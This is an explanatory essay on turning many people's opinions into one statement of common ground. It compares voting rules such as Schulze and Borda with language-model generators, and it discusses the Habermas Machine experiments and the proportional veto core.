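# Voting rules and language models as ways to find a population's common ground in text

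## What is being aggregated, and who does the aggregating?

In the study of group decisions, aggregation means combining many people's opinions into a single result. An election produces the name of a candidate, but some groups need a written text. For example, a citizens' assembly writes recommendations on climate policy or electoral reform, and an AI company that asks the public how far a chatbot should adapt to its user's tastes wants more than a yes or no. Somebody then has to arrive at a short text that people with different views can accept as a statement of what they share.

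A voting rule takes everyone's preferences over a list of options and picks a winner by a fixed procedure. A large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to respond to written instructions, can read what people have said and write a statement of their common ground. Voting rules have the longer history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the field that studies them, social choice theory, in the eighteenth century. Most of the field's results assume a short list of options that everyone knows beforehand, an assumption that doesn't fit text well.

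### A ballot made of sentences

Social choice theorists call each option on a ballot an alternative. Here an alternative is one candidate statement, and there is no practical limit to how many exist, because softening a verb or adding a condition creates a new one. No ballot can list them all, so someone has to decide which statements to include, and that decision can determine the outcome. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) give the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, which offered the status quo or a clean break with the European Union. Voters could not choose an intermediate option, even if one would have had far more support.

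Participants can write the statements themselves. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, describe online platforms where people submit statements about a policy question and vote on those of others. The chosen statement can then be no better than the best one a participant wrote.

The other bottleneck is how much voters can read and compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* points out that ranking all the candidates is very demanding when there are many, because voters find it hard to tell them all apart. A hundred statements make 4,950 pairs to compare. And if a process writes new statements as it goes along, voters won't have expressed a view on those written after they voted. Fish and colleagues conclude that such a process must extrapolate from what a person has said to predict what she would think of a statement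 she has never seen.

Once there is a list of statements, each voter ranks them from best to worst, and the table of all these rankings is called a preference profile. A voting rule is a fixed procedure that picks a winning statement from any such profile. Because the rule gives an answer for every possible profile, mathematicians can prove theorems about it before anybody has voted. Rankings don't record how strongly voters prefer one statement to another, so a voter who finds her second choice almost as good as her first can submit the same ballot as one who finds it barely tolerable.

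### Four voting rules

Plurality is the most widely used voting rule. The winner is the statement that the most voters rank first, and lower rankings do not count.

Instant runoff (the Hare rule) also starts from first-place votes. If no statement has more than half of them, the counters delete the one with the fewest and transfer each of its ballots to the next remaining statement on that ballot. They repeat this until a statement has a majority.

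The Borda count gives each statement points based on where each voter ranks it. With *m* statements, a voter's first choice receives *m* − 1 points, her second *m* − 2, and so on down to 0 for her last. The statement with the most points wins.

Schulze's rule compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote is called the Condorcet winner, and *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types*, a 2026 paper on voting systems, states that such a statement is always the only Schulze winner. Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner because the majorities form a cycle. Suppose 40 voters rank X over Y over Z, 25 rank Y over Z over X, and 35 rank Z over X over Y. Then X beats Y by 75 to 25, Y beats Z by 65 to 35, and Z beats X by 60 to 40. Schulze's rule also counts indirect victories along a path of head-to-head wins, and a path is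 only as strong as its weakest win. The path from X to Z through Y has strength 65, while the strongest path from Z back to X is the direct one, at 60. X also comes out ahead of Y, by 75 to 60, so X wins. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives a method for this computation whose running time grows with the cube of the number of alternatives.

Markus Schulze proposed the rule in 1997, and the software project Debian adopted it in 2003. By his own count, more than 200 organisations with a total of over four million members were using it in October 2026 (Schulze 2018, *The Schulze Method of Voting*, since updated).

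These rules can pick very different winners from the same ballots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates where plurality elects a candidate whom 13 voters rank last. Borda and instant runoff both elect a second candidate, and Schulze elects a third, who beats every rival one on one.

### Sixty against forty

All four also agree on some profiles, one of which is central to the problem. In it, 100 voters rank three statements. A majority of sixty ranks A first and B last, a minority of forty ranks B first and A last, and everyone ranks C second.

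| Rule and what it counts | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality: first places | 60 | 40 | 0 | A |
| Instant runoff: first places in round one | 60 | 40 | 0 | A |
| Borda: points | 120 | 80 | 100 | A |
| Schulze: head-to-head wins | 2 | 0 | 1 | A |

Instant runoff elects A in the first round, because its 60 first places are a majority. Borda gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, so A gets 60 × 2 = 120, C gets 100 × 1 = 100, and B gets 40 × 2 = 80. A also beats each of the others head to head by 60 to 40, which makes it the Condorcet winner, so Schulze must elect it too. All three rules choose A over C, even though 40 voters rank A last and nobody ranks C last.

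Choosing A is not a mistake by Schulze's own standard, which is that a good rule keeps down the number of voters whom the result overrules. Choosing A overrules the forty, who would have preferred either of the other statements, while choosing C would overrule the sixty who prefer A to it. The sixty may care a great deal while the forty hardly mind, but it is just as possible that the sixty are lukewarm and the forty cannot stand A, and the profile would look the same. The encyclopedia's entry on voting methods treats this second possibility as the core of the "tyranny of the majority". Someone who asked for common ground, rather than the view of the larger side, therefore has reason to hesitate over A. The proportional veto core, which gives groups of voters veto power in proportion to their size, is one way to formalize that concern.

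The same example shows how much the result depends on who writes the statements. Suppose a fourth statement is added, a rewording of C that every voter ranks directly below C. The voters' views of A, B and C haven't changed, but a first place is now worth 3 points and a second place 2. A therefore gets 180 points and C gets 200, so Borda elects C. Or suppose that A comes in two wordings, and that 35 of the sixty voters who favor A prefer one and 25 the other. Plurality then elects B, with its forty first places. Voting theorists call such near-copies clones. Schulze proves that his rule is independent of clones, and it still elects A in the first variation and one of A's wordings in the second. A language model can easily produce many versions of the same statement, so this protection matters more when choosing among generated texts than among politicians.

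### Where a language model comes in

Any process that works on open-ended text needs new statements and people's opinions of them. Fish and colleagues call a request for a new statement a generative query, and a question about one person's preferences a discriminative query. In their framework, a generative query returns the statement that best satisfies a chosen group of people, and a discriminative query returns a number for how well a statement captures one person's view. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) uses less demanding queries. Its generative query draws one statement at random from a fixed distribution, such as the output of a language model given a certain prompt. Its discriminative queries ask a voter which of two statements she prefers, or which in a set she likes least. Either the voter or a model that imitates her can answer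 these questions.

In its most limited role, a language model writes the candidate texts and people rank them. A model can also predict people's votes. Peters describes the general approach, called virtual democracy, in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*. Virtual democracy trains a preference model on each voter's past choices, then has the models vote on new decisions. Researchers have built trial systems like this for kidney exchanges, food donations and moral decisions in self-driving cars.

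Prediction saves people the reading, but it doesn't stop a majority from winning every decision. Peters gives an example with the same proportions as the one above, in which 60% of the people who rate a chatbot's answers dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them. A standard rule that aggregates the ratings one prompt at a time would advise against emojis on every prompt. Peters would instead use a proportional rule, which tracks how often each rater has had their way, and expects emojis to win on about 40% of prompts. This remedy relies on having many decisions to share out, whereas a group that wants one statement has only one decision to make.

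In these roles, a voting rule can still make the decision. A language-model aggregator makes it instead, either as a selector, which picks one of the existing statements, or as a synthesiser, which writes a new one. Chooi and colleagues tested selectors by giving a GPT model either 20 or 100 statements and asking which would serve best as a consensus. In some versions they added the voters' rankings or descriptions of the voters, who were invented people played by a model. They also tested synthesisers, which they call generative voting rules, and varied the information in a similar way, down to a version that received only the topic.

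The instructions given to a synthesiser can include a voting rule. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) gives the prompt for a model fine-tuned (trained further for one task) to write "a single, coherent consensus view" from many people's opinions. The model is instructed to include arguments from all valid opinions and to respect the majority's decision. Before deciding which way the consensus leans, it is to count the opinions of each type and compare the counts with half the total. This is close to majority rule, with the minority's reasons included in the statement. A reader who saw only the finished statement could not tell that the model had been given this rule.

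A language model can also apply or choose the aggregation rule. Designers of group recommenders, systems that suggest, say, one restaurant to several friends, have tried both. Some have asked models to carry out a prescribed rule, and *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) reports that success depends on how complex the group is and how the preferences are laid out. In *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026), the model chose among several rules to suit each group, and people rated the resulting recommendations on a scale from −3 to 3. The model's choices had the highest average ratings for perceived fairness (0.82) and consensus (0.81), and came just behind one fixed rule on satisfaction (0.68 against 0.70). These results are mildly encouraging, but they measure how fair a recommendation seems to people, not whether a group of a given size is guaranteed representation.

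In hybrid systems, a language model writes and a voting rule decides. The best known is the Habermas Machine, a 2024 system for group deliberation in which a fine-tuned model drafts statements and Schulze's rule chooses among them. Voting can also take place during the writing. Peters imagines a committee in which each member has a model instructed to get that member's views into a compromise document, and the models vote on every next token (a fragment of a word). He acknowledges the drawback that models with more voting weight can overrule one with less in the middle of its sentence.

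### Guarantees and new sentences

Voting rules have the advantage that their behaviour can be known in advance. Schulze's proofs hold for every possible profile, and anyone who has the profile can repeat the count. The guaranteed behaviour may still be undesirable. Chooi and colleagues object that Schulze's rule is inherently majoritarian and will override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority, as happens to the forty. But they can make that objection because the rule's behaviour can be inspected. Language models offer nothing comparable, and Fish and colleagues call them "notoriously impervious to theoretical analysis".

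A voting rule can only choose from the statements on the ballot. If those are A, B and C, one of them will win, even if all hundred voters would have ranked some other statement D first. A synthesiser might write D, but it might equally write something that sounds conciliatory and that the forty like no better than A. The only way to tell is to show the new text to the voters, or to models of them, and see where they rank it.

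Fish and colleagues propose to split the work along this line, first proving what a process guarantees if every query gets a perfect answer, then measuring how close a real language model comes to answering that well. They describe the theoretical half as future-proof because the theorems will still hold as models get better at answering the queries. This seems right, but whether the guarantees apply in practice then depends on the measurements. If a model predicts the forty people's rankings wrongly, the guarantee holds for the predicted rankings rather than the ones those people would have given.

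## How does the Habermas Machine combine a language model with a vote?

The Habermas Machine predicts how people would vote on a set of statements and holds an election with those predicted votes before showing any statement to real voters. Researchers at Google DeepMind built it to help small groups find common ground on political questions. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a political theorist known for his work on how people reach mutual understanding through discussion. Several of them had built a similar system in 2022 that averaged people's predicted agreement instead of counting votes.

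### The forerunner: averaging predicted agreement

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues asked small groups of people in the UK to write short opinions on questions such as whether to renationalise the railways. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, turned each group's opinions into candidate consensus statements. The members rated the quality of every candidate and how far they agreed with it, each on a seven-point scale. The researchers then fine-tuned Chinchilla on the candidates with the highest quality ratings. They left the agreement ratings out of this step so that the model would keep producing statements with different stances.

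The agreement ratings were used to train a second model, called a reward model, which is a language model that outputs a score instead of text. It took the question, one person's opinion and one candidate statement, and its score estimated how much that person would agree with the statement.

For each group, the system wrote 16 candidates and scored each one for every member. It then used a welfare function to combine each candidate's scores into a single number, and kept the candidate with the highest number. The function raises each member's score to the power 1 − α, averages the results, and raises the average to the power 1/(1 − α). At α = 0 this is the ordinary average, which economists call utilitarian. As α grows, low scores count for more, and in the limit only the least satisfied member's score matters, a standard associated with the philosopher John Rawls. The formula is undefined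 at α = 1, so the function instead takes the *n*th root of the product of all *n* scores.

The choice of α can decide the winner. Suppose three members of a five-person group would rate statement A 6 and the other two would rate it 2, while all five would rate statement C 4. A wins under the utilitarian average, 4.4 to 4. C wins under the Rawlsian standard, 4 to 2, and under the product version, 4 to about 3.9.

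In practice, Bakker and colleagues found that changing the welfare function made no reliable difference to the average rating or the lowest one. They tentatively suggest that the utilitarian version already produced statements that took both majority and minority views into account.

In more than 70% of comparisons, groups preferred the system's statements to the output of a Chinchilla model that had only received a prompt. In about half of the rounds, members started on different sides of the question, and in 40.8% of those rounds the system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. Participants also preferred their favourite model statement to their favourite opinion by another member 65% of the time. This last result is less impressive because members wrote the opinions to state their own views, not to find a consensus.

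Bakker and colleagues tested whether the system's statements reflected a group's particular opinions or were just sensible and well written enough to please any group. They had the system write some statements from the opinions of only three or four of a group's five members, without telling the group. The members left out agreed with these statements less than the others did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), but rated the statements' quality almost the same. The system was therefore responding to the particular opinions it received. The gap in agreement is modest, perhaps because the members left out often shared a view with someone who was included.

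### From averages to elections

Averaging ratings only makes sense if one person's 6 means the same as another's. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the Habermas Machine's developers, calls this assumption questionable. It adds that averaging may reward participants who overstate how much they like or dislike something. The Habermas Machine keeps the reward model but uses only the order of its scores.

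Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the full procedure. A group, usually of five people, spends about 15 minutes on each question:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
2. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla receives all the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
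3. A smaller reward model, with 1.4 billion parameters, scores every candidate for every member on the basis of that member's opinion. Sorting the scores gives each member's predicted ranking.
4. Schulze's rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to give the members several winners to compare. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) puts the number at four.
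6. The members rank these finalists themselves, and Schulze's rule picks a winner from their real rankings.
7. Each member privately writes a critique of that statement. The system uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to produce revised statements, and the members rank those too.
8. The members say whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one.

The researchers trained the reward model on earlier participants' rankings, split into pairs. They used the Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap between two statements' scores determines the probability that a person prefers one to the other. Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point means about 73%. A predicted ranking discards these probabilities. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues propose that a future system could account for the model's uncertainty when it counts the votes.

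Most of the choosing happens in the simulated election. It picks each of the four finalists from 16 candidates, so the members read only four of 64 statements. Their vote can correct a bad prediction about those four, but it can't bring back a statement that the reward model wrongly predicted they would dislike.

The system therefore depends heavily on the quality of its predictions. Tessler and colleagues compared their fine-tuned system with a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger, then-recent model, and found evidence that their own performed better. They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. According to the 2026 follow-up, the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements. In the 2022 system, by contrast, fine-tuning the model that wrote the statements raised agreement considerably, and choosing among 16 candidates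 added a smaller improvement.

### Trials with people

The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents. In one experiment, Tessler and colleagues compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators. They formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as its mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but they received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Neither the machine's statements nor the mediators' went through the critique stage. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length.

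A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective than those of amateur mediators. The panel's ratings of the two did not differ significantly on whether they included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly. The machine's advantage therefore seems real but small, and there is no sign that it comes from better treatment of minority views.

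Critiques improved the statements. In three further cohorts, with 1,692 participants in 349 groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first winning statement in 64% to 68% of cases. To check whether people simply favoured a text they had put more work into, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then compare statements from two versions of the system, only one of which received the critiques. The groups ranked the statements from that version higher.

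Participants also rated their own position on each question before and after the session. A group's agreement is the gap between the share of members on one side and the share on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 points and a unanimous one scores 100. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in the first cohort the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without seeing any group statement, and their agreement did not change, so exposure to other views is not enough to explain the effect. A human mediator might produce it too, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where the mediator's statement had beaten the machine's.

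This measure does not show who changed their minds or why. A group that goes from a 3–2 split to unanimity gains 80 points whether the two dissenters were convinced or merely gave in. Opinion moved towards the initial majority more often than towards the minority. Across the three cohorts, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

For the last trial, the team worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run citizens' assemblies. They recruited 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The participants met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in 2023, without the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally includes. Every group discussed the same nine questions, and opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them.

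| Position | Support before | Support after | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | *p* < 0.001 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% | *p* < 0.001 |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | *p* < 0.05 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | *p* < 0.05 |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | *p* < 0.05 |

Views on Brexit did not move at all. Tessler and colleagues also checked whether a slant in the model's statements could have caused the shifts. Groups that received more statements on the "agree" side were not significantly more likely to move that way (*p* = 0.15), and the researchers conclude that bias in the model was not responsible. However, a test on 200 people can miss a modest effect, so the result does not rule out bias. Every group in the assembly used the machine, so there was also no unmediated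 group for comparison.

### How much weight do minorities get?

To find out whether the statements simply repeated the majority's opinion, Tessler and colleagues measured each text's position between yes and no. They used a sentence encoder, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question they encoded the opinions, the group statements and two reference texts, one agreeing with the proposal and one disagreeing. They then measured where each opinion and statement fell along the line between the two references.

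The researchers then treated each group statement's position as a weighted average of the members' positions, with weights that add up to 1, and estimated the weights by regression across many groups. The minority's weight is the sum of its members' weights. Suppose three members stand at +1 and two at −1. A statement at 0.2 gives the minority a weight of 0.4, because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. This is exactly proportional, since the minority is two of the five members.

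Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Tessler and colleagues interpret this to mean that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority. They present the result as evidence that the system avoids the "tyranny of the majority".

The evidence supports that claim for the average group, but the minorities in some groups could still be ignored. For example, half of the groups split three to two could receive a statement at +1, which gives the minority no weight, while the other half receive one at −0.6, which gives it a weight of 0.8. The average weight would be 0.4, which looks perfectly proportional even though no group received a proportional statement. Tessler and colleagues ran the regression separately for each kind of split, so an overweighted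 minority of one can't offset an underweighted minority of two, but groups with the same split can still offset each other. The average would also hide anything the ignored minorities had in common, such as their views on one particular topic.

The measurement is rough. The positions of the opinions account for only 41% of the variation in how the members rated their own stance. A scale from no to yes also leaves out conditions and reasons, which may be what a dissenter cares about most. Someone who would accept a higher minimum wage if small firms were exempt won't be satisfied by a more lukewarm yes that omits the exemption. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in 2026 that the measure is imperfect, because common ground often involves new framings that are more than a mixture of the original opinions. Giving weight to both camps also doesn't guarantee that either will accept the statement,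 since both may dislike one that is halfway between them.

The vote doesn't guarantee proportional weight. Under Schulze's rule, the sixty voters prevail over the forty whether their rankings are real or predicted. The proportional average probably comes from the candidate statements, if the model tends to write ones that already combine the members' opinions. That tendency isn't guaranteed either, because according to the 2026 follow-up, the system had no special mechanism for making the candidates diverse or representative beyond preventing duplicates.

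### Criticisms and replies

Political theorists have mostly objected to the system's goal. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design makes agreement inevitable, because the process can't end by finding that people's positions are irreconcilable. He also thinks the developers misread Habermas, who, on his account, regards openness to agreement as a precondition for genuine discussion but considers consensus itself unattainable. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions the nature of the agreement such a machine produces. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises his argument, optimising for consensus may conflict with the autonomy that deliberation is meant to express.

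The developers had already answered part of this objection. In 2024 they wrote that people may endorse a statement because they see it as the outcome of a fair process, a kind of "settled disagreement", without fully sharing its view. The 2026 follow-up adds that common ground could be a statement that the group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another, leaving the dispute for a later vote or negotiation. A system that wrote such statements whenever they were accurate would meet much of the objection. But the developers trained the system they tested to maximise endorsement, and they describe its output as statements of shared values that begin with words like "We believe".

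Another complaint is that the members never talk to one another. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the procedure a very controlled form of deliberation for this reason, and Palomo Hernández objects that participants cannot defend their opinions or challenge anyone else's. The developers reply that people may be more candid in private, and they report that participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints. They concede that the format may lose the trust and empathy that grow in face-to-face discussion, and they consider it an open question whether people will accept and carry out an agreement without these.

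Two of Palomo Hernández's other points have less force against the present system. He criticises the developers for letting a language model generate the discussion questions and then filtering them by hand, but he grants that participants could choose the questions themselves. He also calls the system's idea of fairness utilitarian, but that describes the 2022 version, which maximised average agreement, whereas the 2024 version counts rankings.

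The developers acknowledge that the system does not check facts, so ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. They also note that the reward model may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, whose votes would then count equally but represent them less well. A third problem they raise is that participants may misstate their views to influence the result. Judging by the minority-weight figures, critiques may pull the revised statement towards dissenters, which would give a member a reason to sound more dissatisfied than she is.

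### Larger groups and successors

The team that built the system ran all of these trials, using groups of at most five people discussing UK issues. They have published their data, so others can check the analysis. They warn that with much larger groups, a system that optimises for endorsement might produce short, bland statements, and that people would find it hard to verify a summary of a thousand opinions.

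They propose working in tiers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would find common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally across the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level. But the result may depend on the seating. If 100 residents share a minority view and one of them sits at each table, they are outnumbered nine to one everywhere, and their view may disappear before the second tier. If they instead fill ten tables of their own, the statements from those ten tables will express it.

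The 2026 follow-up points to Supernotes, a similar tool that drafts fact-checking notes for the social network X, and describes the early evidence as promising. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on participants' behalf, because people have limited attention and would otherwise have to read, write and return as a discussion develops. The Habermas Machine predicts how people would rank statements, but they still write the opinions and critiques themselves. If a representative writes those too and misrepresents a person's views, the error can affect every later step, and that person may never see the text where it first occurred.

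## What makes a statement common ground rather than the majority's view?

The Habermas Machine makes its final choice with Schulze's rule, which picks the statement that sixty voters out of a hundred like best even if the other forty like it least. Few people would call that statement common ground, but explaining why requires a definition. Chooi and colleagues use the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin developed in 1981 and 1982 for elections with a short list of candidates. It is defined by what groups of voters can block rather than what they can win.

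### Veto power in proportion to size

The idea grew out of a simpler procedure called voting by veto, which *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) traces to a 1978 paper by Mueller. The options are the status quo and one proposal from each voter. Voters take turns striking out the option they like least. Since there is one more option than voters, exactly one survives, and nobody gets their worst outcome. But the order of the turns can change the result, and the procedure only works with that exact number of options.

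Moulin avoided both problems by giving groups veto power roughly in proportion to their size. With *n* voters and *m* options, a group of *k* voters can veto *mk*/*n* options, rounded up to a whole number, minus one. A group blocks an option if every member prefers each option in some set to it, and the group has enough vetoes to remove everything outside that set. The core consists of the options that no group blocks.

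Moulin proved that at least one option always goes unvetoed, and that giving groups more than a proportional share of the vetoes would let some electorates veto everything. With two voters, the core contains each option that both rank in the top half of their lists, unless there is another option they both prefer. According to Ianovski and Kondratev, nearly every rule that two parties use to choose an arbitrator picks from this set.

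They don't claim the core is right for every decision. In their example, sixty people rank *a* over *b* over *c*, and forty rank *b* over *c* over *a*. The core contains only *b*. If the options are candidates for president, there is a good case for *a*, because 60% of the public would constantly oppose *b*. If they are meeting times, *b* is better, because *a* would leave the hall half empty. If they are settlements of an armed conflict, *a* is unlikely to stop the violence. A statement of common ground is more like a settlement than a president, since it fails if one side rejects it.

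### From a list to a distribution

Counting options doesn't work when a language model can always write another one. Chooi and colleagues therefore replace the number of statements with a probability. Their statement distribution, D, gives the chance that a generator will write each possible statement, and the weight of a set of statements is the chance that the next one belongs to it. A coalition *T* blocks statement *a* if all its members prefer every statement in some set *S* to *a*, and

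weight of *S* > 1 − |*T*|/*n* + ε,

where |*T*| is the number of voters in the coalition and ε (epsilon) is a tolerance. When ε is 0, a coalition of 30% of the voters needs a set with more than 70% of the weight, and a coalition of 60% needs more than 40%. A larger ε makes blocking harder. The critical epsilon of a statement is the smallest ε, starting from 0, at which no coalition can block it. If the list is finite and every statement on it has equal weight, the statements with a critical epsilon of 0 are exactly those in Moulin's core.

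Of the hundred voters in the earlier example, sixty rank A first, C second and B last, while forty rank B first, C second and A last. Suppose each statement has a weight of one third.

- The forty all prefer B and C to A. Those two have a combined weight of 0.667, and a coalition of forty needs more than 0.6, so the forty block A. Its critical epsilon is the difference, about 0.067.
- The sixty all prefer A and C to B. Their combined weight is again 0.667, and a coalition of sixty needs only 0.4, so B has a critical epsilon of about 0.267.
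- The sixty prefer only A to C, and the forty prefer only B. A weight of 0.333 isn't enough for either group, so C survives with a critical epsilon of 0.

The core contains only C, although plurality, instant runoff, Borda and Schulze all elect A. Chooi and colleagues interpret critical epsilon as the share of voters one would have to ignore in each coalition to stop every veto. If seven of the forty dropped their objection to A, the remaining 33 could no longer block it. For B, 27 of the sixty would have to drop their objection.

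The protection depends on the size of the minority. If the split were 70% to 30%, the minority would need a weight above 0.7 to block A but would have only 0.667. The majority could block C, because it would need a weight above 0.3 and A has 0.333. The core would then contain only A. So a core statement need not be a compromise, and a 30% minority can still end up with its least favourite statement.

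The tolerance also ensures that the core is never empty. With infinitely many statements, the core can be empty at ε = 0, but for any ε above 0 it always contains at least one statement. Chooi and colleagues give an example of an empty core in which the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each half as likely as the one before, and every voter prefers higher numbers. Whichever statement is chosen, all the voters would prefer the next one.

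### Whoever sets the weights can choose the winner

Now suppose the generator writes A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each. The sixty prefer A to both B and C, and A's weight of 0.5 is more than the 0.4 they need, so they block both. The forty still prefer B and C to A, but B and C now weigh only 0.5 together, less than the 0.6 the forty need, so they can't block A and it is the only statement left. A generator that mostly wrote B would leave only B.

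| Weights of A, B and C | Critical epsilon of A | Critical epsilon of B | Critical epsilon of C | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.067 | 0.267 | 0 | C |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.1 | A |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | B |

For these voters, A is the only core statement if its weight is above 0.4, and B is if its weight is above 0.6. If both weights are below those limits, the core is C. Whoever controls the generator could therefore make any of the three statements the official common ground without changing any votes, so the choice of distribution is political. Chooi and colleagues accept this when they describe the distribution as a yardstick for how much influence each coalition deserves and say that it must be broadly acceptable to the voters.

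Equal weights have problems too. On a finite list, anyone can move the core from C to A by adding a second version of A, which raises the combined weight of the two versions to a half. On an infinite range of options, the relevant ones can have zero weight. Chooi and colleagues imagine that the options are all the numbers from 0 to 1, and that 99 voters like only 0 while one likes only 1. Both 0 and 1 have zero weight, so both may be vetoed, depending on how ties are broken.

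They suggest several other sources for the weights. One is a base model, which is a language model that hasn't yet been trained to be an assistant. They cite research suggesting that base models are more politically moderate than the assistants made from them. But a moderate model would not represent a population that isn't moderate. Another suggestion is a model fine-tuned to be neutral ground, but then somebody has to decide what neutral means.

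In their own experiments, they draw a voter at random and have a language model write a statement from that person's point of view. This is the most democratic of the options, because a view gains weight when more people hold it, but it can also bring back majority rule. If each of the hundred voters contributed her favourite, A would have a weight of 0.6, B 0.4 and C 0, and the core would contain only A. The same happens whenever more than half of the voters contribute the same favourite. To protect the forty, some of the sixty would have to contribute statements that the forty can accept. How well the core protects minorities therefore depends partly on how varied the generated statements are.

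The last suggestion is to weight statements by how much people value them. Each voter divides one point among the statements, and a statement's weight is the average share it receives. This adds information about how strongly voters feel, which rankings leave out. Suppose the sixty prefer A only slightly and give 0.4 to A, 0.35 to C and 0.25 to B, while the forty can't stand A and give 0.6 to B and 0.4 to C. A's weight is then 0.24, B's is 0.39, and the core is C. If the sixty strongly prefer A and give it 0.8, its weight is at least 0.48 and the core is A. This seems a sensible way to distinguish the two cases, but it requires measuring how much people value each statement, and voters who know how the weights work have a reason to exaggerate. For example, any of the sixty could help protect A from the forty's veto by giving it her whole point.

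### Ninety-nine neutral statements and one insult

Chooi and colleagues object to the Habermas Machine partly because of how it treats near-copies. They write that its developers chose Schulze's rule because it is independent of clones, and they see this independence as a disadvantage. In their example, a language model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority the rest of the time. The system draws 99 neutral statements and one insult, and the voters regard the neutral ones as interchangeable.

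Suppose 51 of a hundred voters would enjoy the insult and rank it first, while 49 rank it last. A clone-proof rule treats the 99 neutral statements like a single one, so the insult wins by 51 to 49. Under the proportional veto core, the 49 can block the insult because the statements they prefer to it have a total weight of 0.99, and they need more than 0.51. Even two of them could block it, since two voters need more than 0.98. The 51 can't block the neutral statements, because the insult is the only statement they prefer to all of them, and it has a weight of 0.01.

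The example relies on the model usually writing decent statements. Suppose instead that it writes 99 insults and one neutral statement, and that 98 voters prefer the neutral statement while two prefer the insults. The two can block the neutral statement, because the statements they prefer to it have a total weight of 0.99 and they need only 0.98. The 98 can't block the insults, because they need a weight of 0.02 and the neutral statement has only 0.01. The core therefore consists entirely of insults, whereas Schulze's rule picks the neutral statement.

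So the dispute is about whether the number of similar statements is informative. If it reflects how many people hold a view, a clone-proof rule discards useful evidence. But the number shouldn't count when it comes from a model's tendency to repeat certain phrasings, or from a participant who has submitted the same idea fifty times. Chooi and colleagues need the number to reflect how many people hold a view, which is why their choice of distribution matters so much.

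Their second objection is that clone-proofness is brittle, because it only applies when every voter ranks the copies next to each other. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, confirms this in theory. He measures how close two candidates are to being clones by the share of voters to remove, or the number of swaps to make in the rankings, before they become exact clones. With four or more candidates, none of the three best-known clone-proof rules, including Schulze's and instant runoff, keeps its guarantee if the clones are even slightly imperfect. The problem looks smaller in practice. In data from Scottish local elections, mini-jury deliberations and figure-skating competitions, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less likely removing one of them was to change the winner, especially under the clone-proof rules. Small differences in wording therefore mean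 that Schulze's protection is no longer proven, but they are unlikely to make it useless.

### Rival definitions

One can also argue that majority rule expresses what a group thinks, because no majority prefers another statement to the Condorcet winner. Chooi and colleagues object to Schulze's rule partly because it is guaranteed to elect that statement, and partly because it satisfies the mutual majority criterion. This criterion requires that if more than half of the voters prefer every statement in a set to every statement outside it, the winner comes from that set. A 51% majority that votes together can therefore exclude every statement that the other 49% would accept. This may be reasonable for choosing a policy, but the winning statement then expresses only the view of the 51%.

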